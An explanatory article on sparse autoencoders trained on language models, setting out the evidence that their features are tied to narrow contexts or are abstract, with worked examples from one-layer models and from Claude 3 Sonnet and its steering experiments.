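# Context-specific and abstract features in sparse autoencoders trained on language models

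## How sparse autoencoders turn activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active features from a dictionary that may hold thousands or millions. Researchers use SAEs mostly on language models, hoping that each feature will represent one thing a person can name. Many features appear to, but the kinds of things they represent vary considerably. Some fire only in one setting, such as Arabic script or base64 strings (binary data written as text). Others fire on one subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages. Researchers disagree about whether this mixture comes from the model or the SAE, and much of the disagreement depends on how SAEs work.

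### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called the activation vector. In some layers, each number is the output of a single unit, called a neuron. Early interpretability research examined neurons one by one, which worked badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

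The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that some of these directions must overlap, because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. A reading of one feature therefore includes a little of the features that overlap with it. This does little harm if the features are rarely active together.

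*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) used tiny networks to show the trade-off between storing more features and avoiding interference between them. When features were active most of the time, a network with two dimensions for five features stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour. A nonlinear readout can remove most of that interference, though it shrinks the true values somewhat.

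Bricken and colleagues tried to train models whose neurons each respond to a single feature, but gave up because training can favor neurons that respond to several. For example, suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, exactly one of which is present at a time, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it produces the neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition. They instead looked for feature directions inside a finished model.

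### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature is active on a token:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers that the SAE learns for feature $i$, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A feature is therefore either off or on at some positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength:

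$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The direction of feature $i$ is $d_i$, and $b$ is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all these numbers to lower a loss, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write as the average over many tokens of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases with the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ is the length of the direction. Without it, the SAE could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

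A sparse autoencoder's loss does not measure whether a person can understand a feature or whether the language model uses it, so researchers have to check both afterwards.

The L1 penalty is meant to limit the number of active features, L0, but it also penalizes how strongly they activate. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that this pushes every positive activation toward zero. Their alternative, the TopK SAE, keeps the $k$ largest features on each token, sets the rest to zero, and is trained on reconstruction error alone.

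Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, proposed a different remedy, the JumpReLU SAE, in which every feature has its own learned threshold. A value above the threshold passes unchanged and a value below it becomes zero. The reason for the threshold is that the encoder's raw value for an absent feature is often slightly above zero. A plain ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering $b_i$ removes them, but then the SAE understates the feature whenever it really is present. With a threshold the SAE can decide whether a feature is on separately from how strong it is. The loss charges a flat $\lambda$ for each active feature:

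$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

A count like this changes in jumps, so it has no slope that training can use. The method substitutes an approximate slope, estimated from values close to the threshold. In use, the main difference from TopK is that the number of active features can vary from token to token, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

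### Dictionary size and L0

Anyone training an SAE has to choose its dictionary size and, either directly or through $\lambda$, its L0. Dictionary sizes have varied widely. The two most recent suites below are *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), trained for Google's open models, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), trained for Alibaba's. Their SAEs are smaller than the largest from 2024 but cover every layer.

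| SAEs | Language model | Dictionary size | Active features per token | Sparsity control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 | Varies by run | L1 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Under 300 on average | L1 |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 | About 16,000 to 1 million | Targets of 10 to 150 | JumpReLU |
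| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | About 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 | TopK |

An SAE's nominal size can overstate how many features it uses. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, 65% of the features never fired over ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million live ones. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7% in a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, but even an SAE of this size misses a good deal of what the model is doing. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

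Neither the dictionary size nor the number of active features per token (L0) has an obviously right value. At a fixed dictionary size, a sparser description is usually less faithful. An SAE can also be both sparse and faithful but still useless. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token, by having an entry for every possible activation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 can be set incorrectly, and find that if it is too low, the SAE mixes features that tend to occur together.

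### Interpreting and testing a feature

The features of a trained SAE come without labels. To interpret a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and look for what they share. When there are millions of features, a second language model has to do this work. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave a model 40 short passages per feature, with the active tokens marked, and asked it for a description. Another model then had to predict from the description which passages activate the feature. They estimated that writing the descriptions costs $200 per million features.

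Researchers can also start with a property of text, such as being in French, and search for matching features. They compare each feature's average strength on French texts with its average strength on other texts, and keep the features with the largest gap. *Qwen-Scope* calls this the contrastive method.

Labels can misrepresent how broad a feature is. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the top passages alone tend to be too narrow for the feature's full range, while labels written from passages across the whole range can be too vague. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored well anyway, because the scoring gave more credit for covering the cases where the feature fires than for excluding the cases where it doesn't. A narrow feature can therefore have a broad label, so counting broad features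 by their labels alone may overestimate how many there are.

Once a feature has a label, the first test is specificity, which is whether the text contains what the label describes when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade how well the text fitted the label, on a scale from 0 to 3, for about a thousand activations of each of several features. The text fitted the label very well when the activation was strong and less well when it was weak.

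Sensitivity is how reliably a feature activates when the thing it represents is present. It is harder to measure than the converse, whether that thing is present when the feature activates. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) took 15 passages that activate a feature, had a language model write ten more like them, and counted how many of the new ones activated it. For SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B, the average fraction was 0.92 to 0.94 at 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 at one million. Even among 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half the new passages or fewer. Flaws in the new passages do not seem to explain the failures, since human judges found 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% for real examples themselves. The averages leave out many features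 because the method discards rare ones and those that need long contexts, which together make up as much as 79% of the total in the largest SAEs.

The score can also fail to separate context-specific features from abstract ones, because the new passages imitate the old ones in every respect, including language and layout. A feature that fires on bridges only in English prose would be tested only on English prose about bridges, and could score a perfect 1.0. Checking whether it also fires in French requires adding French passages.

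Specificity and sensitivity concern what turns a feature on, while steering and ablation test what it does. In ablation, researchers set a feature to zero and see which predictions get worse. In steering, they set it to a chosen value, or add a multiple of its direction to the activation vector, and read what the model writes. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for transit infrastructure at five times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The SAE's training never uses the model's output, so a feature could in principle reflect only a regularity in the text. A sensible effect on the output is evidence that the model uses the feature.

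### Content, form and feature splitting

In an invented example, an English novel has the sentence "The library book was overdue", a French novel has "Le livre de la bibliothèque était en retard", and a code comment reads "send a reminder if the library book is overdue". The content is what the text refers to, which in all three is the same overdue book. The form is how that content appears, including its language, script, encoding, modality (text or image), and whether it is prose or code. A dictionary could represent the three texts in two ways.

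| Text | Features active in dictionary A | Feature active in dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| English novel | "overdue book" and "English prose" | "overdue book in English prose" |
| French novel | "overdue book" and "French prose" | "overdue book in French prose" |
| Code comment | "overdue book" and "code comment" | "overdue book in a code comment" |

In dictionary A, "overdue book" is an abstract feature because it responds to the same content across several forms. Dictionary B has only context-specific features, each of which responds to the content in one form. A needs fewer features overall: 1,003 for a thousand ideas in three forms, compared with 3,000 for B. But each text activates two features in A and only one in B, and a sparsity penalty favors fewer active features.

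Suppose the model's vector for the French sentence is the sum of a direction for the overdue book and a direction for French prose. Dictionary A rebuilds this vector exactly from two features, and dictionary B rebuilds it exactly from one feature whose direction is the sum of those two. Comparing their reconstruction errors therefore doesn't reveal which dictionary matches the model. But if the model represents the idea differently in French, so that no sum of the two directions gives the right vector, dictionary A leaves an error. Content-form entanglement is the degree to which a model's representation of content depends on the form in which the content appears.

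Dictionary size also affects how specific the features are. Bricken and colleagues found that a larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, and called this feature splitting. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature became two and then eleven as the dictionary grew. These features split by content, into more specific subjects. Features could also split by form, with a single "overdue book" feature splitting into the three in dictionary B. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept tends to get its own feature once the number of live features is about one over the concept's frequency in the training text. French text about overdue books is rarer than text about overdue books in general, so if features for such combinations appear at all, we would expect them in larger dictionaries.

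Real dictionaries contain both context-specific and abstract features. It is unclear whether the language model stores content together with form or separately, and whether an SAE can reveal which. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return the model's "true features", many of them tied to narrow contexts, and that small dictionaries merge these features. Another view is that the model represents concepts separately from language and format. The main evidence for this is that Templeton and colleagues found features that respond across languages and to images. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argues that the sparsity penalty may lead an SAE to learn common combinations instead of the individual features, in which case the SAE rather than the model merges content with form. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do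 Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that any dictionary size yields the model's own units, because smaller dictionaries are incomplete and the features of larger ones can often be decomposed into others.

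## The view that models hold many features tied to one context

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that many of the "true features" an unlimited dictionary would find are very narrow, such as one for the word "the" in abstract algebra and another for "the" in field theory. Similar features would form clusters, with directions close together. A small dictionary has too few entries to give each feature in a cluster its own, so it would learn a broader feature that covers roughly the same cases less precisely.

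On this view, a larger dictionary describes the same features of the model as a small one, but in more detail, so the exact dictionary size matters less than it might seem to. If the conjecture is right, strange features should also make sense on closer inspection, because each is either a cluster of related features merged into one or a very narrow feature whose purpose nobody has worked out yet.

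The evidence comes from the one-layer model, which has 512 neurons and one attention block that moves information between tokens. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, and then trained the SAEs on its neurons' activations.

### Features for scripts and encodings

One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary responds to Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu text. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Bricken and colleagues identified Arabic by its characters, so Arabic written in Latin letters would need a separate test.

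The feature misses some Arabic. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits many Arabic characters in two. The main feature usually fires on the second half of such a character, and a different feature fires on the first. So even at this dictionary size, several features each cover part of the Arabic script.

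The model also uses the main feature. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters and slightly better at predicting a period, which other scripts share. When the researchers held the feature at its highest observed value, the model continued a list of numbers from 1 to 10 with Arabic text. No single neuron has the same function, and even the one whose activity best matches the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part.

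Other contexts have features of their own. One feature fires on DNA sequences, and near the end of a long sequence it is the only active feature. It also fires on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the sequence starts, and ablating it makes the model worse at predicting the letters that follow. Another feature fires on Hebrew, and a related one fires on the first half of split Hebrew characters.

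Bricken and colleagues checked whether these features were accidents of one training run by training a second model from different random starting values, with its own SAE. The Arabic, DNA and Hebrew features all had counterparts in the second SAE, with activation correlations of 0.91 or 0.92. Over all features, the median correlation with the best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This rules out most accidents, though SAEs that distorted both models in the same way would also produce matching features.

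Script and DNA features show that the model represents form. They are weak evidence about whether it stores content and form together, because a model that stored them separately would also need an Arabic-script feature. How features change as the dictionary grows is better evidence for the conjecture.

### How one base64 feature became three

The 512-feature dictionary has one base64 feature, which seems to fire on every token of every base64 string. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three, and the 16,384-feature dictionary has many more. Of the three in the 4,096-feature dictionary, one fires mostly on letters, another fires mostly on digits, and the third fires on only some strings, with no rule that was obvious at first.

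The letter and digit features predict almost the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives much lower scores to digits. This is because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so it would split "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". If the current token is a lone "8", the next token can't be a digit, because the tokenizer would have merged the two. The model has learned to use this information, which is available even when the string is random.

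The third feature took longer to explain. thebasepoint (2023), one of the study's authors, recounts in a social media thread that a colleague, Brian Chen, noticed that the feature responded strongly to "ICAg", the base64 encoding of three spaces. Chen then decoded the feature's examples, and all of them were readable text, usually code. The strongest examples for the letter and digit features contained no such text. So the third feature separates encoded text from other encoded data.

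This is probably the most persuasive case of splitting in the study. Nobody was looking for either distinction, and both follow from facts about the strings that anyone can check. A dictionary that divided base64 arbitrarily would be unlikely to divide it in these ways.

### One token in many contexts

Bricken and colleagues use the term token-in-context feature for a feature that responds to a particular token in a particular setting, such as "<" in HTML. Some of these features make sense. For example, "die" is an article in German and a verb or noun in English, so it makes sense for a model to represent the two separately. But one of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts, even though "the" means much the same thing in physics as in mathematics. The researchers had not expected to find so many features for "the" and for other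 common words and punctuation marks.

Small dictionaries are odd in a different way, because some of their features fire on every occurrence of one token and on nothing else. One such feature fires on " P", the first token of words such as "Pattern" when the tokenizer splits them in two. A language model can learn which tokens usually follow " P" without using its neurons, so it does not need a feature in the neuron layer that only detects " P".

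Bricken and colleagues suggest that the model has many " P" features instead of one, each with its own context and predictions, and that a small dictionary can't tell them apart. Larger dictionaries do contain a range of " P" features that fire in different contexts, as this explanation predicts.

One of the study's controls weakens the argument a little. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys whatever the model has learned, and trained an SAE on the result. That SAE also had many single-token features, for tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". The shuffled model has no learned cluster of contexts for "file", so a single-token feature can appear just because a token produces similar activations wherever it occurs. The shuffled model's other features made much less sense, and fired on what looked like arbitrary subsets of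 code or mathematical markup. So the trained model's context features do seem to depend on what it learned.

Some features are narrower still, such as one that predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". In a large dictionary, features fire one after another through part of "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a stock phrase in software licenses, as if the model had memorized it. Another feature fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and predicts the period that comes next. It is active on 0.02% of tokens, which reflects how much scientific writing the Pile contains. A model trained on different text would presumably have different narrow features.

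### Different predictions and similar directions

The strongest argument for the conjecture is that split features differ in what they predict as well as in where they fire. This is easy to measure in a one-layer model, because each active feature changes the score of every possible next token by an amount nearly proportional to the feature's strength.

| Feature | Dictionary size | Next words it favors |
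|---|---|---|
| "The" in mathematical prose | 512 | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| "The" in machine learning | 16,384 | dataset, classifier |
| "The" in abstract algebra and topology | 16,384 | quotient, subgroup |
| "The" in gravitation and field theory | 16,384 | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

The SAE has separate features for "the" in algebra and in field theory, and each favors the vocabulary of its own subject. SAE training never uses the model's output, so there would be no reason for this match if the division came only from the SAE. The model must therefore process "the" differently in the two subjects.

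A feature's predictions can also explain some activations that seem out of place. The feature for "the" in mathematical prose also fires, more weakly, on "special" and "this". The feature predicts mathematical noun phrases, and all three words can come before one, though "the" does so most often.

Shared predictions may also explain why similar features have similar directions. Suppose two features fire on periods, one in news stories and one in legal documents. After a period, the next token usually begins with a space and a capital letter, so both features should raise the scores of such tokens. If $W$ is the matrix that turns the neurons' activations into scores, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the features' directions, then $W d_1$ and $W d_2$ have to be nearly equal. This is simplest if $d_1$ and $d_2$ are themselves nearly equal, with a small difference for the vocabulary of news or law. Confusing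 the two features would also cause only small errors, since most of their predictions agree.

This differs from *Toy Models of Superposition*, where features push one another apart and end up evenly spaced. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the earlier account had left out something important. They thought features might cluster because they fire together, but suspected that having similar effects on the output matters more.

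The clustering is weaker evidence for the conjecture than the predictions. In this model, the 512 neuron activations are reduced to 128 numbers before the output, so even quite different directions can have the same effect. We would also expect similar directions if the SAE had formed each feature by adding a shared direction for "the" to a separate direction for algebra or field theory, as Till's explanation by the sparsity penalty implies.

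### Features merge as well as split

Bricken and colleagues compared the features that respond to technical writing in dictionaries of different sizes. Starting from three features in the 512-feature dictionary, they linked features across dictionaries whenever their activations were similar enough. The larger dictionaries made finer distinctions, for example between "the" and "a", which precede slightly different nouns. Some features split at the next size up, while others partly merged, so the links didn't form a tree in which each narrow feature descends from one broad feature. This suggests that small dictionaries don't simply group narrow features into broader ones.

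One reason may be that each token-in-context feature falls under two broader features. "The" in physics, for example, falls under both a token feature for "the" anywhere and a context feature for any token in physics. In small dictionaries, token-in-context features often start out as one of these broader features. The narrow features form something like a grid, with tokens along one side and contexts along the other, and a small dictionary can merge the cells by row or by column. Bricken and colleagues suggest treating these features as a two-dimensional family. A grid fits the conjecture, but we would also see one if the model stored only the token and context features and the SAE learned a separate feature for each combination.

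It is also unclear where the splitting ends. Larger dictionaries kept revealing rarer features, so the study did not reach the complete set that the conjecture describes. Bricken and colleagues allow that some features might form continuous families, in which case no finite list would be correct and a dictionary could keep dividing them indefinitely. Even a complete list might be hard to interpret, because, as *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out, a model could be built from basic directions even if few of them matched concepts that people find interpretable.

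### Could separate features make the same predictions?

The different predictions for "the" show that the model uses the distinction between algebra and field theory, but not that it has a dedicated feature for each combination of "the" and a subject. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a dissertation that reprints the study, gives two possible explanations. Either the model represents "the" and the subject separately and the SAE combines them, or the model itself has combined features, at least in part.

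The terms for these two arrangements come from neuroscience. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains them with colored shapes. In a local code, each combination has its own neuron, such as one for red circles and another for red squares. In a compositional code, some neurons stand for colors and others for shapes, so a red circle activates one of each.

Reading information out of a model's activations doesn't always show whether the model has one abstract feature or many context-specific ones. Researchers often do this by training a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property such as "red". Olah points out that a probe would succeed on a local code with no feature for red, by adding up all the neurons for red things. In the same way, a successful probe for "physics" would not show that the model has a separate physics feature.

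A compositional code can produce most of the predictions in the table above, because adding to a token's score multiplies its odds. Suppose that, compared with some unrelated word, a feature for "the" makes "quotient" 10 times more likely and a feature for algebra makes it 20 times more likely. When both are active, "quotient" becomes 200 times more likely, without a special feature for "the" in algebra. The same applies to "gauge" in field theory.

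The digit feature for base64 has a similar alternative explanation. If the tokenizer also merges neighbouring digits in ordinary text, a general feature for lone digits could lower the score of digits as the next token in every context, and a single base64 feature could supply the rest of the prediction.

There are predictions that separate features can't make. In physics, people often write "the field", meaning a particular one. In algebra, "a field" is a common phrase, because a field is a type of structure. Suppose the odds of "field" against some other noun were as follows (the numbers are invented):

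| Previous word | Physics | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| "a" | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

If the previous word and the subject contribute separately, changing "a" to "the" must multiply the odds by the same amount in both subjects. Here it multiplies them by 4 in physics and divides them by 4 in algebra. To get this right, a one-layer model needs features that respond to the combination. Olah makes the same point about shapes. A later neuron can pick out black circles and white triangles, while ignoring black triangles and white circles, only if the combinations have their own neurons.

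Bricken thinks the model probably does have combined features to some extent, such as one for "the" in physics, because they would allow sharper predictions and so lower the model's loss. With separate features, the scores after "the" in physics are just the sum of the scores for "the" and the scores for physics. He also accepts that the L1 penalty may be pushing the SAE too far toward sparsity, since a local code uses fewer active features than a compositional one.

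The argument explains why a model might learn combined features, but it doesn't show that the model has learned a hundred of them for "the". A direct way to test this would be to find cases like "field", where adding separate contributions gives the wrong answer, and check whether the narrow features account for the difference. The words the study lists for its split features, such as "quotient" and "gauge", don't require combined features.

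### How much the narrow features matter for predictions

In the one-layer model, the larger dictionary captures more of the information that the model uses for prediction. Replacing the activations with the 4,096-feature SAE's reconstructions preserved 79% of the neuron layer's contribution to prediction, compared with 94.5% for the 131,072-feature SAE. Some of the gain may come from rare subjects that the smaller dictionary missed altogether, rather than from splitting.

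Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tested this more directly on GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model with twelve layers. They suspected that standard SAEs spend many of their features on patterns in the data that hardly affect the model's behavior. They put the SAE's output back into the model and trained the SAE to leave the model's predictions unchanged, rather than only to reconstruct activations, while keeping a sparsity penalty. A second version also had to keep the activations in later layers close to their original values, so that the model would compute its predictions in a similar way.

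| SAE at layer 6 | Active features per token | Live features | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Trained on predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Trained on predictions and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAE in the last row damaged the model's predictions slightly less than the standard one did, with roughly half as many active features and about 11,000 fewer live ones. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was also 0.04 lower than in the standard SAE. For the SAE trained on predictions alone, it was 0.166 lower. Braun and colleagues read the lower similarity as a sign of less splitting, because split features tend to have similar directions.

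These results count against a strong form of the conjecture, in which every split in a standard dictionary reflects a distinction that matters to the model. A weaker form could still be true, because an SAE with 15,000 live features has plenty of room for narrow ones, and crowding is only an indirect measure of splitting. The SAE trained on predictions alone is also hard to interpret as a list of the model's own features, because retraining it from a different random start produced quite different features. The version with the later-layer requirement didn't have this problem.

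### The limits of a one-layer model

We should more or less expect context-specific features in a model with one layer of neurons. Those neurons are the last step before the output, so any combination of token and context that affects the prediction has to appear there. In a deeper model, an early layer could represent the token "the" and the physics context separately, and a later layer could combine them. Even a model that represents token and context separately in most of its layers might therefore have many token-in-context features near the output.

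A one-layer model also has little opportunity to build abstract concepts. Bricken and colleagues found features for Australia, Canada and Africa that predict place names from those regions where a place name would fit grammatically. Their features for people were much narrower, for example responding to one person's name and predicting the words likely to follow it. They found nothing that clearly resembled the emotion neurons that earlier researchers had described in a model trained on images and text. The scarcity of abstract features in this small model is weak evidence about larger models such as Claude 3 Sonnet, where Templeton and colleagues did find some.

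Features that depend heavily on particular tokens are common in larger models too. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that all but 24% of the features in a GPT-2 small SAE responded to at least one token on its own. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the top-ranked candidates for reasoning features in models including two versions of Gemma 3. Between 30% and 78% of these features had more than half of their total activation on just 30 tokens, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

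Neither result shows that larger models have a separate "the" for every subject, since a feature can depend on one token and still fire on it in every context. The SAE's training may also partly explain the results. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that an SAE favors surface-level features when it is trained to reconstruct the activations of one token at a time. Much of the information in an activation vector identifies the current token, and an SAE has to account for that before anything else.

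## The view that models hold concepts apart from language and format

A deeper model can identify what a text is about in its early layers and select words in its late ones. This allows for another view, that capable models store much of their content in a form shared across languages and media. A model would then store its information about the Golden Gate Bridge in one representation, which an English sentence, a Greek sentence or a photograph could activate. Other features would track language and format so that the model could answer in the right ones.

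One reason to expect models to share representations across languages is that they would have less to learn. A model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge separately for each language would have to learn from Vietnamese text alone that the bridge is in San Francisco before it could use that fact in Vietnamese. With a shared representation, it could use what it had learned from English text.

Much of the evidence comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on its middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there, so the results may not hold for other layers.

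### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature in the largest dictionary fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. To test whether it depends on English, Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every language they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

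This is a demanding test, since the dictionary has millions of other features, some of which could have represented the language or script instead. Shared spelling can't explain the result either, because the bridge's name has no Latin letters in the Chinese and Greek sentences and is translated in the Vietnamese one.

Features with different degrees of abstraction can be active on the same token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest feature is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge itself. The second is for the word "bridge" in several languages. The third is for phrases that contain "Golden Gate" and seems to depend more on the wording. The fourth fires on the word for "bridge" in the names of particular bridges, including the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke", and the fifth fires on the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

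The bridge feature also fires on images of the bridge. The researchers trained the SAE on text alone, so the connection between the images and the text must come from the model. The model must give images of the bridge activation vectors that point at least partly in the same direction as those for text about the bridge.

An SAE trained only on text can't learn features for things that appear only in images, so it can't show how much of the model's image content is separate from its text content. Images also strongly activated some features unrelated to their content, so the researchers excluded every feature that fired on an image of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature was the most active on an image of the bridge, ahead of two features for San Francisco and its phone numbers and one for landmarks and nature trails.

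When the researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but not that the effect is independent of language. They could test that by steering the feature during a conversation in French and checking whether the model writes about the bridge in French.

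### The code-error feature

Code is useful for testing abstract features because it is usually clear whether a program is wrong. Templeton and colleagues began with a short Python function for adding two variables, "left" and "right", in which "right" was misspelled as "rihgt". One feature in the smallest dictionary fired almost continuously on the misspelled name. They then changed the input in several ways.

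| Input | Does the feature fire? |
|---|---|
| The variable "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme | Yes |
| "Turn rihgt" in English walking directions | No |
| Division by zero in Python | Yes |
| A Python call that repeats a message −1 times | Yes |

The feature also fired on array overflows, on attempts to add a string to a number, and on plainly false assertions such as 1==2. It may not cover every kind of error, and the researchers suspect that the model has many features for different kinds.

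The code-error feature fires on the same mistake in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It is therefore abstract with respect to programming language but context-specific with respect to code and prose. Calling a feature abstract tells us little unless we also say which change of form it still fires under. A feature can also fire under a small change along one dimension but not a large one. Some of the model's features for basic Python syntax also fire in Java, a similar language, but not in Haskell, a much less similar one.

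The comparison with English changes the content as well as the form. In the program, "rihgt" refers to a variable that doesn't exist, so the program fails, whereas someone reading the walking directions still knows which way to turn. The feature may represent something like "this will fail", which isn't true of the directions. A fairer test would use a prose description of a bug, such as "the program crashes because someone misspelled the variable".

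At least one other feature does connect code with prose, firing on both code with security vulnerabilities and abstract discussion of them. It also fires on images of people bypassing security measures. When the researchers set the feature to five times its highest value, the model wrote C code with a buffer overflow that it otherwise avoided.

Steering the code-error feature also had the expected effects. With the feature set to three times its highest value, the model invented an error message for a correct program. The message was a standard Python error, but it contained the false claim that Python cannot add two integers. The feature also fires on errors in C and Scheme, so other features presumably supplied the Python format.

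Setting the feature to minus five times its highest value made the model ignore a real bug and predict the output of the corrected program. With an extra Python prompt at the end of the input, the model rewrote the function without the misspelling, though this result depended on the details of the prompt.

### The addition feature

Another feature responds to what a function does rather than what it is called. It fires on the name "bar" when the program defines "bar" to add two numbers, but not when "bar" multiplies them. It also fires when "bar" contains no plus sign but calls another function, "foo", that does the adding, and it stays off when the called function multiplies.

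A feature that detected plus signs or particular names would fail these tests. To pass them, the model has to work out what "foo" does and apply that to "bar". The examples are all in Python, so they show that the feature generalizes across names and program structures, but not whether it generalizes across programming languages.

The steering result suggests that the model uses the addition feature when it works out what code will output. Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. When they set the feature to five times its highest value, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

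### Faces made of text

More recent Claude models have features that respond to things depicted in pictures made of text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes experiments with ASCII art, which builds a picture from keyboard characters, and SVG, a code format that describes a picture as a list of shapes. The researchers removed all comments and labels, so neither picture contained words identifying it as a face. One feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 fired on the eyes in both pictures and on prose about eyes in several languages.

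The eyes in these pictures are an "@" sign and a circle, which usually have nothing to do with eyes. An "@" doesn't activate the feature by itself, but it does after an underscore and a few slashes that suggest a forehead. In SVG, a circle has to come after a larger circle that forms the face. When the researchers moved the eyes to the start of the file, the feature stopped activating on them, even with the rest of the face present, because the model reads from start to finish and processes the eyes before it reaches the face.

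In an SVG drawing of a dog, a feature for mouths fired on the curves of the dog's mouth. When the researchers moved those curves away from the eyes in the code, the feature fired most strongly on the dog's collar, a red rounded rectangle. The model seems to infer what each shape is from its appearance and position, which would explain this error, since the collar could plausibly be a mouth.

It is less clear how much these features depend on details of form. Anthropic reports that the eye feature is sensitive to the color of the circles in the simple face, but that such features are fairly resilient to changes in color and size. The researchers ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

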